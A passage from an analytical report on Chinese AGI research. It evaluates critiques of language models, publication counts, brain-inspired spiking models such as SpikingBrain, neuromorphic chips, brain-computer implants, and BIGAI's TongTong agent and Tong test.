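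Others doubt that AGI should be the aim. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more than chasing what Qian calls the "grand narrative" of AGI. He told a panel in January 2026 that the government's AI+ plan emphasizes diffusion and adoption over AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence, while China uses AI on practical problems of development. Ren also has an interest in promoting deployment, because Huawei sells the equipment it requires.

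### How the objections look after 2026

The claim about mathematics has held up worst. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Some 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

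These results also don't fit the comparison with a student who memorises the answers to old exams, because nobody had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem to put into the training data.

Zhu could fairly reply that he said expanding the parameters of existing models would not produce AGI, and that today's systems are more than enlarged versions of the 2023 models. Developers also train them by trial and reward to reason in steps, run many copies at once and check the output with proof software. His narrow claim about parameters may therefore be right. But these methods all build on language models, without the new cognitive architecture that Zhu considers necessary. Hannas and colleagues were wrong in the same way in January 2025, when they wrote that step-by-step reasoning brought improvements but could not make up for the missing "reasoning engine".

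In 2026 Zhu put more weight on social intelligence, which includes guessing intentions, catching what people leave unsaid, and understanding duties and rights. 晓静 reports that he regards it as the last barrier to AGI and believes every current model fails completely at it. The second claim is too strong. *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on High-order Theory of Mind Tasks*, a 2024 paper that Hannas and colleagues cite, concerns reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes. Such written tests are much easier than living among people, so Zhu may still be right about the harder skill.

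Three of the older objections hold up better:

- **Energy.** Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is an extravagant way to think, next to a brain that needs about 20 watts. This objection is about who can afford AGI, however, and not about whether language models can reach it.
- **Continual learning.** People learn all day without forgetting how to read. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, lists "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages old skills, among the main flaws of large models. Yao Shunyu of Tencent (not to be confused with Andrew Yao) said in January 2026 that people don't know how to do continual learning or long-term memory, or whether anyone can. He builds language models for a living and has nothing to gain from running them down.
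- **Physical skill.** Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from a person's competence, but also far from the helplessness one would expect of a system that knows only words.

Yao Shunyu's remark also fits his view of China as a fast follower. He said researchers there "prefer to work on safer problems", but the alternative paths consist almost entirely of risky ones. If he is right, China is not an especially good place to pursue them.

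### What the publication counts measure

Because statements are easy to make, CSET's analysts have also looked at what Chinese scientists publish. Hannas and colleagues began in 2022 with a list of some 30 organisations in three groups: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and links between brains and computers. They gave no overall count of papers, and said that methods that need large amounts of data and compute received most of the resources and attention, in China as elsewhere. They also reported a survey of Chinese AI researchers from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, in which 74 per cent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI.

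That report's treatment of Xiamen University shows how such a search can mislead. Seth Baum had dropped the university from his worldwide survey of AGI projects in 2017, and Hannas and colleagues looked for signs of a revival. They found papers containing AGI terms, a visiting post for Ben Goertzel, and a professor who called one technical problem the "key to AGI". They acknowledged finding no active AGI programme, but concluded that this probably made no difference because the university was moving in that direction.

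The largest count came a year later, when CSET assembled 850 papers from 2018 to 2022. The analysts chose a dozen topics that they regarded as leading toward AGI, such as memory, sensemaking and embodiment, and searched for them in Chinese and English. Each paper received two points if an expert approved it, and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. The analysts took author names from papers with three or more points and used them in the next round of searching. Further searches, including of conferences and institute websites, and several rounds of pruning produced the final 850 papers, which had more than 2,000 authors.

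This is good evidence that many Chinese scientists work on abilities an AGI would need. It does not show what share of Chinese AI research this work makes up, because the analysts deliberately excluded thousands of routine papers. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce their choices, and they made no comparison with other countries. One of their checks is also partly circular. They found 17 of the 20 organisations from the 2022 report among the 850 papers and took this as confirmation of the earlier list, but they had searched for papers by scientists they knew from their earlier research.

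CSET's figure for Beijing also needs correcting. The analysts add up the papers from five Beijing institutions, get 587, and call this 70 per cent of the collection, but their sum counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the five. They also report an average of 3.9 papers for each of 370 Chinese institutions, or about 1,440 appearances in all. The five Beijing institutions account for about 41 per cent of those appearances, which still puts Beijing well ahead.

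For the January 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers from 2021 onward that combined a term for AGI with a term for language models. They found 35 papers in the database and another 43 on the web. They rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on problems that keep large models from becoming general. Three of the 24 deal with brain-inspired algorithms. At least four, judging by their titles, are attempts to improve language models, and one is about the new possibilities that ChatGPT opens up for economics. Scientists who work on fixing flaws in language models have not necessarily given up on them. BIGAI, whose founder considers language models a dead end, contributed to 10 of the 24.

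The December 2025 study counts papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025. Tsinghua comes first with 43, roughly one a month.

| Institution | General AI, 2018–2022 (CSET) | Problems of LLMs, from 2021 (Hannas and colleagues) | Embodied AI, 2022–2025 (Hannas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 | 18 | 26 |
| CASIA | 152 | 5 | no separate figure |
| Tsinghua University | 139 | 11 | 43 |
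| BIGAI | 39 | 10 | outside the top 12 |

The numbers in the last two columns are small. For rough comparison, the 2022 report credits one Tsinghua institute with 1,132 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020 alone. CSET did not apply the same method to Chinese papers on language models or to American papers on embodied or brain-inspired AI, so a rising count could mean that China is turning to other paths, or only that AI research is growing everywhere. American and European scientists such as Yann LeCun and François Chollet criticise language models in much the same terms, and a search for their papers would also find many.

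Keywords are also hard to interpret, because once governments start paying for "embodied intelligence", a robotics laboratory has every reason to put the phrase in its titles. Zhu himself complained to 晓静 that as attention moves from large models to agents to embodied AI to world models, there is a lot of relabelling along with real progress. Hannas and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of this work will bring AGI closer and how much will simply make better robots.

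### Whether the push comes from below

Qian explains the ambition without assuming a master plan. In this account, Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the ambition comes from researchers and company founders. Many of them have come to picture AGI as a model that takes in sights and sounds as well as text, predicts how the world will respond, acts through a body and learns from the result. They then describe their work in the state's terms. Some state-backed laboratories, for instance, justify AGI research as a contribution to the AI+ plan.

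Qian argues that chip shortages encourage this, because laboratories short of compute have a motive to favour theories in which robots, factories and physical data matter more.

Some of the dates support the idea that researchers moved first. According to CSET, brain-inspired research in China began at least three years before the central government recognised AI as a separate discipline. The number of papers on embodied AI jumped in the first quarter of 2023, before the city of Beijing endorsed the field that May. Hannas and colleagues link the jump to the founding of robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but by their own timeline the Beijing centre opened in November, after the jump. The 2022 report also lists 69 awards from the national science foundation for work on AI and the brain in 2018, averaging about $118,000 each. This looks more like a foundation answering applications than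 a government directing a project, although the list is incomplete and omits two much larger grants for brain mapping.

The part about chips fits the dates less well, because embodied AI and brain-inspired research are both older than the export controls. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was working on embodied AI in the 1980s. The chip shortage may still explain why such ideas have attracted more interest lately.

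Qian's evidence that scientists influence China's top leaders is uneven. Zheng Nanning's briefing of the Politburo in April 2025 is solid evidence, since Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world. The similarities Qian finds between the scientists' language and the new Five-Year Plan are weaker evidence. One is the term "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), which Zhang Yaqin used in a 2025 speech on AGI. But the State Council had already used it in its 2017 plan, and Xi Jinping had spoken of "group intelligence" by 2020, so Zhang may have borrowed the term from the state.

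Top-down and bottom-up influence are also hard to separate in a system where scientists become officials. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", including embodied and group intelligence. Wu is also a computer scientist, a former university president and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so his remark could be counted as an official's view or a scientist's. On balance, Qian's account explains the pattern of statements and papers better than a central plan does, as long as "bottom-up" isn't taken to mean independent of the state, which funds most of these institutes and chooses which scientists to listen to.

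Qian also warns against inferring Chinese intentions from the terms Chinese scientists use. Many people in American laboratories expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Chinese scientists seldom talk this way. Yet in September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds its own experience back into its training and had discovered more than 100 new network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched for the term would have missed both.

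## Brain-inspired models, chips and brain-computer links

The main scientific argument for copying the human brain is that it is the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and it runs on about 20 watts. But nobody knows which of its features produce the intelligence. A nerve cell has a membrane full of ion channels, makes thousands of connections and communicates in pulses. Some of these features may be essential to thought, while others may just be what evolution had available. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 needs four differential equations to describe the voltage of a single cell, which makes it far too slow for a large network, so most brain-inspired AI uses much simpler models.

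### How a spiking neuron works

The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose state is a single number, its voltage. At every time step some of the voltage leaks away and new input adds to what is left. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and its voltage drops back to zero. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give an equation for this, which in its simplest form is:

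*v*(t+1) = λ · (1 − *s*(t)) · *v*(t) + *x*(t+1)

Here *v* is the voltage, *x* is the input and λ is the share of the voltage that remains after the leak. The value of *s* is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, so the factor (1 − *s*) sets the old voltage to zero after a pulse.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is a steady 0.6. The voltage starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 (half of 0.6, plus 0.6) and then to 1.05. The neuron then fires and resets, so it sends a pulse every third step. With a steady input of 0.4, the voltage approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it, so the neuron never fires.

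The energy saving comes from this silence. In an ordinary network, every unit passes on a number at every step, and the chip multiplies each number by a weight before adding up the results. Pan and colleagues put the energy for one 16-bit multiplication and addition at 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so updating a unit with 1,000 inputs uses 1,500 picojoules. A pulse always has the value 1, so the chip only has to add the weight. An 8-bit addition uses about 0.03 picojoules. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs fire, the update uses about 3 picojoules.

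That comparison overstates the advantage of spikes. Ordinary networks can also use 8-bit numbers, at 0.23 picojoules per operation, which reduces the 1,500 picojoules to 230. It also leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory and send pulses to the right place. *DarwinWafer* (2025), a paper on a Chinese neuromorphic system, reports 4.9 picojoules for each synaptic operation, roughly 160 times the energy of the addition alone. It also gives a peak efficiency that works out at about 1.6 picojoules, so the figure evidently depends on conditions. Ordinary chips have overheads too, and spikes may still use less energy, but the margin is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

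### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Backpropagation fails here because a tiny change in a parameter usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires. If the voltage is 0.9 and the threshold is 1, raising the voltage to 0.91 still produces no pulse. The slope of the output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so backpropagation can't use it to determine which way to adjust the parameters.

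Surrogate gradients get around this by using the slope of a smooth curve in place of the real one when the training algorithm works backward. The neuron still fires or stays silent as usual. A common choice for the slope is 1 / (1 + (π(*v* − threshold))²). With a threshold of 1, this gives a slope of 0.91 at a voltage of 0.9 and 0.09 at a voltage of 0, so training adjusts neurons that nearly fired more than those far from firing.

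A spiking neuron's voltage at each time step depends on its voltage at the step before, so a graphics processor (GPU) can't compute all the steps at once. A single pulse also carries very little information. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) measured how much spiking worsens a language model's performance. They trained spiking models from scratch, along with non-spiking versions of the same design and ordinary transformers, all on the same text. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. At the largest compute budget for which they trained all three types, the transformer's loss was 2.67, the non-spiking version's was 2.84 and the spiking model's was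 3.06. A transformer trained with a tenth of that compute still did better than the spiking model, with a loss of 3.01.

The trend is more encouraging. As compute rose about thirtyfold, the part of the gap due to spiking shrank from 0.34 to 0.23. At that rate, it would vanish after compute rose another thousandfold. Nobody has tested this, and Saunders and colleagues worked far below the scale of commercial models. They also found that the share of neurons firing rises during training toward 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the example above. This leaves far fewer silent neurons and so less room to save energy.

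Steady improvement with size is a good sign for any alternative path, but the models that improved here are language models.

### SpikingBrain is a converted language model

SpikingBrain is CASIA's attempt to build spiking models large enough to be useful. Xu Bo, the institute's director, supervised the work with his colleague Li Guoqi. The two 2025 models have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and both were built from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba.

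The biggest change was to attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. In the smaller SpikingBrain, some layers compare each token with only the latest 4,000 or so, and others keep a running summary of fixed size. For the larger model, the team also copied parts of the network into 16 "experts". Each token uses one of these, plus another expert that all tokens share. The team then trained both models on at least 150 billion more tokens so that the altered networks could recover their abilities.

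The model uses spikes to pass numbers between the parts of the network. It divides each number by a threshold that adapts to the average size of the numbers around it, rounds the result and writes it in binary. A rounded value of 5 becomes 101, or pulse, silence, pulse. The model has no leak and carries no voltage over from one token to the next, so it keeps very little of the biological neuron, and "spiking" is close to being a name for a number format. Rounding numbers to save memory and power is a standard technique called quantisation, and the 2026 paper describes the spikes largely in those terms.

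SpikingBrain was converted from Qwen, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and it inherited what Qwen had learned. Pan and colleagues correctly say the conversion used only about 2 per cent of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch, but this figure excludes Qwen's earlier training. It is therefore no evidence that brain-like networks learn from less data, which is what Zhu and other critics of language models hope for.

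The small model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 74.2 for Qwen. The large model came closer, with 73.6 against 75.3. The team ran these tests with the spikes switched off. Switching them on lowered the average score across seven tests by another one or two points.

The best-known result is that, with an input of 4 million tokens, the small model starts its answer more than 100 times sooner than Qwen. The team extrapolated that figure because they couldn't run Qwen on so long a text, but they measured a 26-fold gain at 1 million tokens. In their tests on a smaller model, changing the attention cut the wait on a 128,000-token text from 12.6 seconds to 4.7. Adding spikes alone left it at 12.6, because a GPU runs on a fixed clock and can't save time when neurons are inactive. The speedup therefore comes from the new attention, which developers of ordinary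 language models also use. But the new attention also makes the model worse at finding facts in a text. When the team hid a fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens, the original small model found it 98 per cent of the time and the converted one 44 per cent.

SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, repeats the process with a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, and a better recipe. The language version took about 4,700 hours of GPU time, which is very little. It recovers most of Qwen's general knowledge and much less of its mathematics:

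| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.0 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Long documents (LongBench) | 40.0 | 37.0 |

The gap is wider on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Qwen's reasoning version scored 77 per cent, while SpikingBrain's scored 33 per cent, then 47 per cent after more training with Qwen as the teacher. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps mainly to the amount and quality of their training data, and they may be right.

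The claimed energy savings shrank between the two papers. In 2025 the team estimated that spikes would use 85 per cent less energy than 8-bit arithmetic, under what they called "idealized assumptions". In 2026 they designed and simulated a circuit, and the saving in power was 46 to 48 per cent. The energy used per answer may fall by a different amount, because it also depends on how long the circuit takes to receive each number as a series of up to seven pulses. Nobody has yet reported running SpikingBrain on a chip of this kind.

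SpikingBrain is best described as an alternative way of running a language model. It gets its knowledge and most of its weights from Qwen, and it predicts the next token. If Zhu is right that language models cannot become AGI, the same limit applies to SpikingBrain. It also relies on backpropagation, which Xu Bo criticises as a poor copy of the brain. Alibaba used backpropagation to train Qwen, and CASIA used it for the conversion. Other spiking language models are often hybrids as well. According to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026), SpikeBERT learned from Google's BERT, while SpikeLM and SpikeLLM keep several non-spiking parts.

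SpikingBrain may matter more for the hardware it was trained on than for its use of spikes. CASIA trained the 2025 models on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, in a run that lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The cluster used 23.4 per cent of its theoretical capacity, compared with 25.8 per cent for Nvidia's A800 chips in the same set-up. The result is useful to China, which cannot buy the best Nvidia chips, even if spiking models are never widely adopted.

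### Chips that put memory and computation together

An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy moving numbers to and from memory. Neuromorphic chips keep the weights next to the circuits that use them.

Tsinghua University's Tianjic was an early Chinese brain-inspired chip openly aimed at AGI. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, published in *Nature* in 2019, described a chip that could run spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side. A single chip controlled a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. However, the designers had trained a separate network for each skill, and the bicycle could not learn new ones.

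Zhejiang University's Darwin chips are the largest. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with a grid of 576 small computing nodes, all but one of which simulate neurons, up to 2.35 million in total. The chip can also learn as it runs. One of the rules it supports strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, weakens it when the order is reversed, and adjusts the change according to a reward. Xu Bo and Pu Muming would like this sort of rule to replace backpropagation, but the chip's support for it does not show that such a rule can train a capable system.

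*DarwinWafer* describes a silicon wafer that holds 64 of these chips. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in 2025, combines 15 such wafers into a computer with more than 2 billion neurons that uses about 2,000 watts. The university says its neuron count "approaches" that of a macaque, although a macaque's brain has about 6 billion. Darwin Monkey uses about 100 times the power of a human brain and has roughly a fortieth of the neurons.

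Neuron counts are a poor measure of these machines. The previous record-holder, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Zhejiang University reports a little over 100 million synapses per Darwin chip, or about 96 billion for the whole machine. Darwin Monkey therefore has more neurons than Hala Point but fewer synapses, which are where a network stores what it has learned. It has about 40 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in a mammal's cortex typically has thousands.

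One of the two uses Zhejiang University lists for the machine is running a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that reasons, writes and solves mathematical problems. DeepSeek's models are ordinary language models, so this is another language model running on unusual hardware. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about seven times the number of synapses in the machine, so the version in use is presumably a small one. The university doesn't report the model's test scores or how much energy it uses per answer.

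The other use is simulating animal brains. *DarwinWafer* reports a correlation of 0.90 for a simulated zebrafish brain and 0.65 for a mouse brain, where 1 would be a perfect match. Such simulations could be valuable to neuroscientists, but a network can resemble a mouse's brain activity fairly well without being able to do anything a mouse can do. Zhejiang University also calls the machine a "stepping stone" to AGI, but bases this on what it "could" do later.

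China entered this field after others. IBM introduced its TrueNorth chip, with a million neurons, in 2014. The European Union's Human Brain Project supported two large systems, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Ma and colleagues present Darwin3 as an answer to the shortcomings of these machines. They write that TrueNorth allows each neuron too few connections, that SpiNNaker is flexible but wastes energy because it uses conventional processor cores, and that BrainScaleS-2 and Intel's Loihi 2 restrict learning rules too much. They had an incentive to find fault with competing designs, but the comparison shows that Darwin3 belongs to an international line of work. China is among the leaders in neuromorphic hardware, but its published designs show no sign of a breakthrough that others lack.

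Some computer memory has a defect that makes its electrical conductance drift after someone writes to it. A Peking University team led by Yang Yuchao found the drift predictable enough to do part of a calculation, so the memory cells can solve equations that a processor would otherwise have to work through step by step. The team described a chip that works this way in *Science* in July 2026. *Guangming Daily* (2026), in *首款神经动力学芯片问世*, reports that it is 50 to 478 times faster than leading GPUs at jobs such as reconstructing the folded surface of a patient's cortex, and 4 to 36 times faster than specialised chips. The team used a 40-nanometre process, which is many generations old, so factories don't need the most advanced equipment to make the chip. It is very good at one kind of mathematics, and the uses Yang suggests are medical, such as guiding surgeons and screening for Alzheimer's disease.

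### Whether anything here is general

BrainCog, the platform from Zeng Yi's laboratory at CASIA, has a better claim to be an alternative path than SpikingBrain because it starts from brain mechanisms instead of converting a language model. *BrainCog* (2022) offers researchers spiking components for perception and learning, decision-making, reasoning, movement and social cognition, and uses an engine called BORN to show how to combine them into applications.

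However, a toolbox can contain a module for every ability on a psychologist's list without being general. The hard part is making one system use what it learned in one area to solve a problem in another. Language models do this to a considerable degree, which is the main reason people take them seriously as a route to AGI. A convincing result for the brain-inspired path would be a spiking system that learned new tasks from a few examples, or kept learning for months without losing old skills, and did so better than a language model from the same period.

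Continual learning is the most promising area for brain-inspired research, because language models are weak at it and chips such as Darwin3 can change their connections while they run. But neither SpikingBrain paper tests it, and Zhejiang University says only that it "could transform AI adaptability". The measured gains so far are in speed, power and chip area. They would make AI cheaper to run, but some of them depend on chips that nobody has built yet.

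### Brain-computer interfaces

Some Chinese plans aim not only to copy the brain but also to connect it to machines, like the combined human-machine systems in the State Council's 2017 plan. Such "merging" could lead toward general intelligence if a person and a machine together outperform either alone, or if recordings from implants teach engineers how the brain works. So far, only medical implants exist.

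In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle and Tsinghua University. ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026) calls it the first invasive brain-computer interface that any country has approved for sale, though the article also calls the design "semi-invasive". A surgeon places a coin-sized device between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. When a patient with a spinal injury tries to grasp something, the device picks up the brain's signals, software decodes them and an air-driven glove closes the hand.

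All the trial patients improved to some degree, and some also regained other functions, according to People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*. Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that the first commercial operation took place on 13 July 2026, ten years after a car accident impaired the patient's use of their hand.

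These are real benefits for people who had few options, but NEO is less advanced than some other implants. Business Standard's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use* reports that the device was tested in 36 patients, has fewer channels than other implants and sits farther from the brain. Patients must still have some use of their upper arm, whereas more advanced implants have let fully paralysed people send emails and play video games. China approved its simpler device first, while the American company Neuralink, which implanted its first patient in 2024, was still waiting for full commercial approval in March. Other Chinese firms are developing implants that sit closer to the brain. StairMed plans to implant 40 more patients this year, and Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, reports that NeuroXess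 has won a fast-track review for a device that goes under the brain's outer membrane.

None of this is evidence of progress toward AGI. NEO sends signals one way, from the brain to a glove, and they convey little more than "close the hand". A merger of minds would need a device that sent useful signals back into the brain and improved the person's thinking, and NEO does neither. NEO is also a poor tool for learning how the brain works, because electrodes outside the membrane pick up the activity of many cells blurred together. Implants inside the cortex would give better data, but surgeons place them where the patient needs them, which may not be where an AI researcher would want to study.

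Chinese officials have so far handled the implants as medical products. The national health insurance agency gave NEO a billing code within a week of its approval. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) lists narrow eligibility rules, like those for other treatments. Patients must be aged 18 to 60 and have an injury to the upper or middle part of the neck that has been stable for at least six months.

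## Value-driven cognitive architecture and the TongTong agent

Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, starts from the organisation of the mind (what an agent wants, what it can do, and how the two connect), whereas brain-inspired AI starts from nerve cells. Its best-known product is TongTong (通通), a simulated little girl named after the first character of 通用, "general". BIGAI calls her the world's first general intelligent agent.

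The programme follows Zhu's slogan of "small data, big tasks". In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he contrasts this with "large data for small tasks", the statistical approach he says he helped pioneer in the 1990s.

Zhu also compares language models to parrots, which can repeat many words, and contrasts them with crows, which work out how to reach their own goals. The comparison appears in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reprints a March 2025 feature from the journal *Science*. BIGAI and Peking University supported that feature, so it isn't independent reporting. It also presents DeepSeek's cheap chatbot as good news for Zhu's approach, but DeepSeek is a language model, so its low cost is better news for language models.

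### What C, U and V stand for

BIGAI describes an agent by three components, C, U and V, which He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, define as follows:

- **C** is the cognitive architecture, meaning the modules of the agent's mind and the connections between them.
- **U** is a set of "potential functions", which are in effect skills, such as recognising objects, understanding a sentence or planning a movement.
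- **V** is a set of value functions, which cover urges, preferences and social feelings.

Zhu is one of the paper's authors, so these definitions are more reliable than the "Cognition, Utility, Value" in the machine-written summary of Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026). That version is misleading because "utility" normally means how much an agent wants something, which V represents here. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) adds a philosophical reading in which V is the "heart" (心), U is the "principle" (理) by which the world works, and the heart should drive the principle.

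He and colleagues use the example of a hungry agent in a kitchen to explain how the parts interact. A value selector first determines what matters most at the moment, here food. This also depends on the agent's personality, so a very diligent agent might keep working. A skill selector then picks the skills that could help: vision to find ingredients, language to read a recipe, and movement to open the refrigerator.

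With these skills the agent builds a parse graph, a diagram of the scene in which the nodes are objects and the links are relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". It then generates a second parse graph of a future scene in which the selected value would be higher, for example one with a hot meal on the table. The task is the route from the first graph to the second. In simplified notation, where *x* is the scene:

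selected values = *f*(V, personality)

selected skills = *g*(U, selected values, *x*)

present graph = *h*(*x*, selected skills)

target graph = *k*(*x*, selected skills, selected values)

Finally, the agent acts, sees how much its values rose, and adjusts its skills and selectors. If dinner turns out badly, it may cook differently next time or use the microwave.

BIGAI describes the agent as setting its own tasks, in the sense that nobody tells it to cook, but its designers choose the values it starts with. The lowest of the three levels of values concerns the agent itself (food, safety, comfort), the next other individuals (reputation, responsibility), and the highest the group. As the agent satisfies one level, it begins to pursue the next, partly by imitating more experienced agents.

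A sceptic could call this architecture reinforcement learning with a richer reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the program learns which actions earn the most of it. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) reply in *The Tong Test* that BIGAI's values don't belong to any one task, so an agent can prefer tidiness to mess wherever it is. That is a real difference in design, but an engineer could also write a general reward for tidiness. The equations don't solve the harder problem of finding values that lead to sensible behaviour in situations nobody foresaw.

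The theory is also less tied to small data than the slogan suggests. He and colleagues propose using neural networks trained on "large-scale labeled datasets" to build parse graphs. They say their framework can accommodate most existing learning methods, which makes it a convenient common language but hard to prove wrong.

Their mathematical results have a similar limitation. They ask when an agent stops developing, and in the simplest case they assume that C, U and V change according to

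*d*(C, U, V)/*dt* = A · (C, U, V)

where A is a fixed table of numbers. The system settles down if all the eigenvalues of A, which are its growth rates in different directions, are negative. This is correct, but the same proof would apply to the temperatures of three connected rooms. To learn something about minds from it, one would need to know how a real agent's skills and values change, and the equation assumes this instead of explaining it.

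### TongTong and the lost cat

BIGAI launched TongTong in 2024 and demonstrated it live at a forum on 27 April. According to the brochure, the agent combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic in a single loop and learns more efficiently than large models trained on data. BIGAI has also developed an operating system, TongOS, and a programming language, TongPL, for such agents.

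Version 3.0 appeared on 29 March 2026, the last day of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. TongTong now operates in a simulated "AI town" that covers 12 square kilometres and contains other agents and more than 2,000 types of object. World Journal's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026) describes a demonstration in which TongTong was asked to find the owner of a pet cat. It walked through the streets and talked to the agents it met. Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, said that if an object moves or someone starts a conversation, TongTong immediately works out new tasks and a new route. When it has several things to do, it ranks them by importance and by its own values, without human help.

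The press reports don't describe what happened inside the program, but the CUV scheme suggests how it should work. The value selector would choose something like responsibility toward others, and the skill selector would choose vision, speech and walking. The present parse graph would show the cat with TongTong and the owner unknown, while the target graph would show the cat with its owner. The difference between the two would produce a smaller task, asking passers-by. If one said the family lives across the square, the graph would change and the planner would compute a new route.

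The demonstration shows that TongTong can plan and replan, which is useful. But it is weak evidence for the ability that is supposed to set TongTong apart, because TongTong was given its main task. A better test would be to leave a lost cat in the street and see whether TongTong did anything about it without being told to.

Other claims about version 3.0 are announcements. The agent can supposedly tell its own simulated space from flat video of the real world, which would matter if it is to work outside the simulation. It also supposedly keeps a consistent set of values over a long conversation. 何 (2026) reports in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* that TongTong can learn by searching the web, reading books and watching videos. Wu told 何 that TongTong's visible reasoning fundamentally avoids the "hallucinations" of large models, which are false statements presented as fact. Visible reasoning makes errors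 easier to find, but it doesn't prevent a program from reasoning from a false belief.

In August 2026 BIGAI gave TongTong a physical body, a robot called Tong Xiaoyu. China Science Daily's *“通小宇”“通像”亮相* (2026) reports that the robot presented slides at a robot conference, answered questions when the audience interrupted, and resumed where it had stopped. The developers said they had moved TongTong's whole architecture into the robot rather than just connecting a speech model, a vision model and a motion controller. They may be right, but an ordinary chatbot with a voice and a record of the current slide could give much the same performance.

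BIGAI's brochure includes no outside measurement of TongTong's abilities, though it would be a natural place to publicize one. The brochure lists press coverage and a mention in the Beijing government's annual report, but neither is a test of those abilities.

### The Tong test and who marks it

BIGAI has its own measure, the Tong test. Peng and colleagues propose it because they think existing tests miss most of what general intelligence is for. A question-and-answer benchmark has a fixed set of problems, so a system can do well without having to act or notice that something needs doing. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, covers only language. It has also become too easy. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a trial in which judges picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time.

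The Tong test puts the agent in a simulated world with objects and people. A task consists of a start state and a target state, such as an empty cup and a full one. The software can generate any number of tasks by varying the rooms, objects and people, and it should create new scenes for each test so that agents can't memorise them.

The test covers five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning), each with five levels. Peng and colleagues based the levels on milestones in infant development, the judgment of AI experts and a review of how AI has progressed. Cleaning a table, for instance, might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in movement and reasoning. Values also have five levels, from survival needs up to the good of the group. An agent receives six scores, one for each ability and one for values.

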